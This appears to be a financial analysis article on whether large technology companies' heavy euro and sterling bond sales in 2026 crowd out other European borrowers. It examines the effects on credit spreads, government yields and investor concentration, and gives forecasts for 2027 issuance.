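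But October was also a bad month for technology shares, and investors were worried about both the supply of bonds and the profits from AI. If the worry about profits made them nervous about companies in general, crowding out does not explain all of the widening in spreads. Figures for October that separated long, highly rated bonds from short, risky ones would help to show how much it explains.

Some European companies have switched from ten-year bonds to bonds of five to seven years. That fits crowding out too, because hyperscalers borrow heavily at long maturities. A simpler explanation would be that finance directors think rates are unusually high and don't want to fix them for ten years.

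Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, took the calmer view in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. She wrote that the effects on the timing and pricing of similar company bonds had so far been only "small and temporary". She cited Duquerroy and colleagues for this, but their data end on 20 August and so do not show what happened in October.

The evidence suggests that the hyperscalers' borrowing has raised borrowing costs for other strong European companies by between zero and ten basis points, with six a reasonable guess. A company can easily afford that on one bond, but it has to pay the extra every year until the bond matures, and on each new bond it sells while the pressure lasts.

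### Government yields have risen for other reasons too

Lagarde also saw no significant effect on European governments' borrowing costs. Euro-area investors had recently increased their holdings of government bonds while also buying hyperscalers' bonds. Three days earlier, however, Hedgeweek had reported her as saying that technology companies' borrowing contributed to higher government yields. She may have been speaking about global markets, where the letter also describes more competition for funding, or Hedgeweek may have left out a qualification.

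France shows why it is difficult to blame the hyperscalers for rising yields. Its ten-year yield rose from about 3.7% to almost 5% in the six months to early November, according to 第一财经's *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险？* (2026). French public debt is 119% of yearly output and the deficit is still above 5%, so France needs to borrow at least €150 billion a year just to cover its deficit. That is about four times what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised in euros in 2026.

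The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the rise in long-term yields to higher inflation and growing worries about public finances. Energy prices had pushed up inflation, and central banks had raised interest rates in response. These pressures would have made borrowing more expensive even if no technology company had sold a bond in Europe. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), the ECB expects long-term government yields, already at their highest in two decades, to keep rising.

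The case is stronger in the United States, where the hyperscalers borrow much more. Duquerroy and colleagues mention reports that AI borrowing had helped to push up long-term yields there, even after allowing for inflation. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that American output might be 0.1% lower if AI demand caused a third of the rise in yields since February, but it assumed that share rather than measuring it.

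An OECD study of Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Canada found that cities and regions often paid more to borrow where AI use was spreading fastest. It does not show that the hyperscalers crowded out Canadian or European cities, because it looks at where people use AI rather than at who sells bonds. It was also published in January 2026, before Amazon and Alphabet had sold any of that year's foreign-currency bonds.

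### What a large, safe borrower can add

Hyperscaler bonds fill some gaps in the European market. Most companies in the euro area have ratings between A and BBB, while the hyperscalers that borrow there are mostly rated AA- or higher. They also sell more long bonds than European companies do. A pension fund that wanted a safe 20-year company bond in euros used to have few to choose from.

The market has also shown that it can handle very large sales. European companies have traditionally borrowed from banks, and many people doubted that the bond market could supply €10 billion at once. Duquerroy and colleagues attribute the change partly to the ECB's past purchases of company bonds, which drew in more borrowers. A European company that needs a very large sum, perhaps for a takeover, can now cite Amazon's €14.5 billion sale as proof that the market can supply it.

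Lagarde also hopes the new bonds will attract investors who then lend to other companies. An Asian fund might start buying euro bonds because it knows Alphabet, and later buy a German manufacturer's bonds too. This is plausible, since much of the work of entering a market comes at the beginning. Nobody has yet shown how much money has arrived this way, and it would take a lot to match the new borrowing.

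European households save around €1.4 trillion a year, according to European Commission figures in Lagarde's letter. Even €60 billion of hyperscaler bonds would be about 4% of that. Much of the saving goes into bank deposits and houses, so far less is available for company bonds, though that amount could grow if yields stay attractive.

### One industry in both shares and bonds

Technology companies' weight in euro bond indices is about a third of their weight in American ones, so Alphabet's euro bonds diversify a fund that owns only euro bonds. But a European saver who also owns American shares already has exposure to technology companies, and the bonds add to it.

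In November, the ECB paper *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) examined the risks for investors. According to its abstract, euro credit spreads become more closely linked to returns on American shares as the hyperscalers' weight in the market grows. If AI profits disappointed, a pension fund could lose on its shares and its bonds at once.

Most savers would still lose less on the bonds than on technology shares. Suppose a pension fund has €100 million, with €10 million in large American technology shares and €60 million in euro company bonds. Hyperscalers made up around 1.5% of the euro index after the November sales, so the fund holds about €0.9 million of their bonds. If the shares fell by 40% and the hyperscaler bonds by 10%, the fund would lose €4 million on the shares and €90,000 on the bonds.

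Lagarde makes the same judgement about the euro area as a whole. Its investors have lent little to AI companies so far, and a fall in share prices would probably do more damage than losses on those loans. The bigger danger for bond investors is that a crash would make them sell other companies' bonds too.

Insurers and pension funds with long liabilities are more exposed. An insurer that holds €100 million of long-term euro company bonds in line with the market has nearly €8 million in a few hyperscalers' bonds. If investors demanded an extra percentage point of yield on those bonds, the insurer would lose about €0.8 million. Early evidence suggests that insurers and pension funds hold slightly more of the hyperscalers' bonds than their share of the market.

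British savers run a similar risk through the pension schemes and insurers that buy long sterling bonds. Amazon and Alphabet have sold £4.5 billion of sterling bonds that mature in 2041 or later. Farber said that hyperscalers had almost overnight become the leading borrowers in markets such as Britain, Japan and Switzerland.

The risk also extends beyond the five hyperscalers. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* warned of growing concentration in June, after the chipmaker Nvidia sold $25 billion of dollar bonds, its first since 2021. Nvidia earns much of its money from the hyperscalers, so an investor who buys its bonds to diversify away from theirs still depends on their spending.

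### How much more may come in 2027

Forecasters expect much heavier borrowing in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts that hyperscalers will sell $420 billion of bonds, 40% to 85% more than the estimates for 2026 up to late November. ING, a Dutch bank, expects about €60 billion of borrowing in euros, over 50% more than the €38.5 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta borrowed in euros in 2026.

BNP Paribas expects the net supply of investment-grade company bonds in euros (new bonds minus those repaid) to rise by 83% to €192 billion in 2027, with American companies supplying €80 billion to €90 billion. Fidelity International, a fund manager, estimates that technology companies have another €40 billion to €60 billion of European bond sales on the way. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some bonds twice.

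BNP Paribas' forecast implies net supply of about €105 billion in 2026. Without the American companies, the 2027 figure would still be €102 billion to €112 billion, about the same as the 2026 total for all borrowers. The bank evidently expects European companies to keep borrowing despite the hyperscalers, but at wider spreads.

All of these forecasts depend on the companies' building plans, which have changed quickly. A hyperscaler that cut its spending, sold more shares or found dollar borrowing cheaper again would need fewer euro bonds. Investors could also force these plans to change by asking for spreads that make some data centres unprofitable.

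If ING is right, the hyperscalers will have around €115 billion of euro bonds outstanding by the end of 2027, a modest share of the investment-grade index at about 3%. If they keep issuing bonds with maturities as long as they do now, their share of long-term euro corporate bonds could rise from nearly 8% to around 15%.
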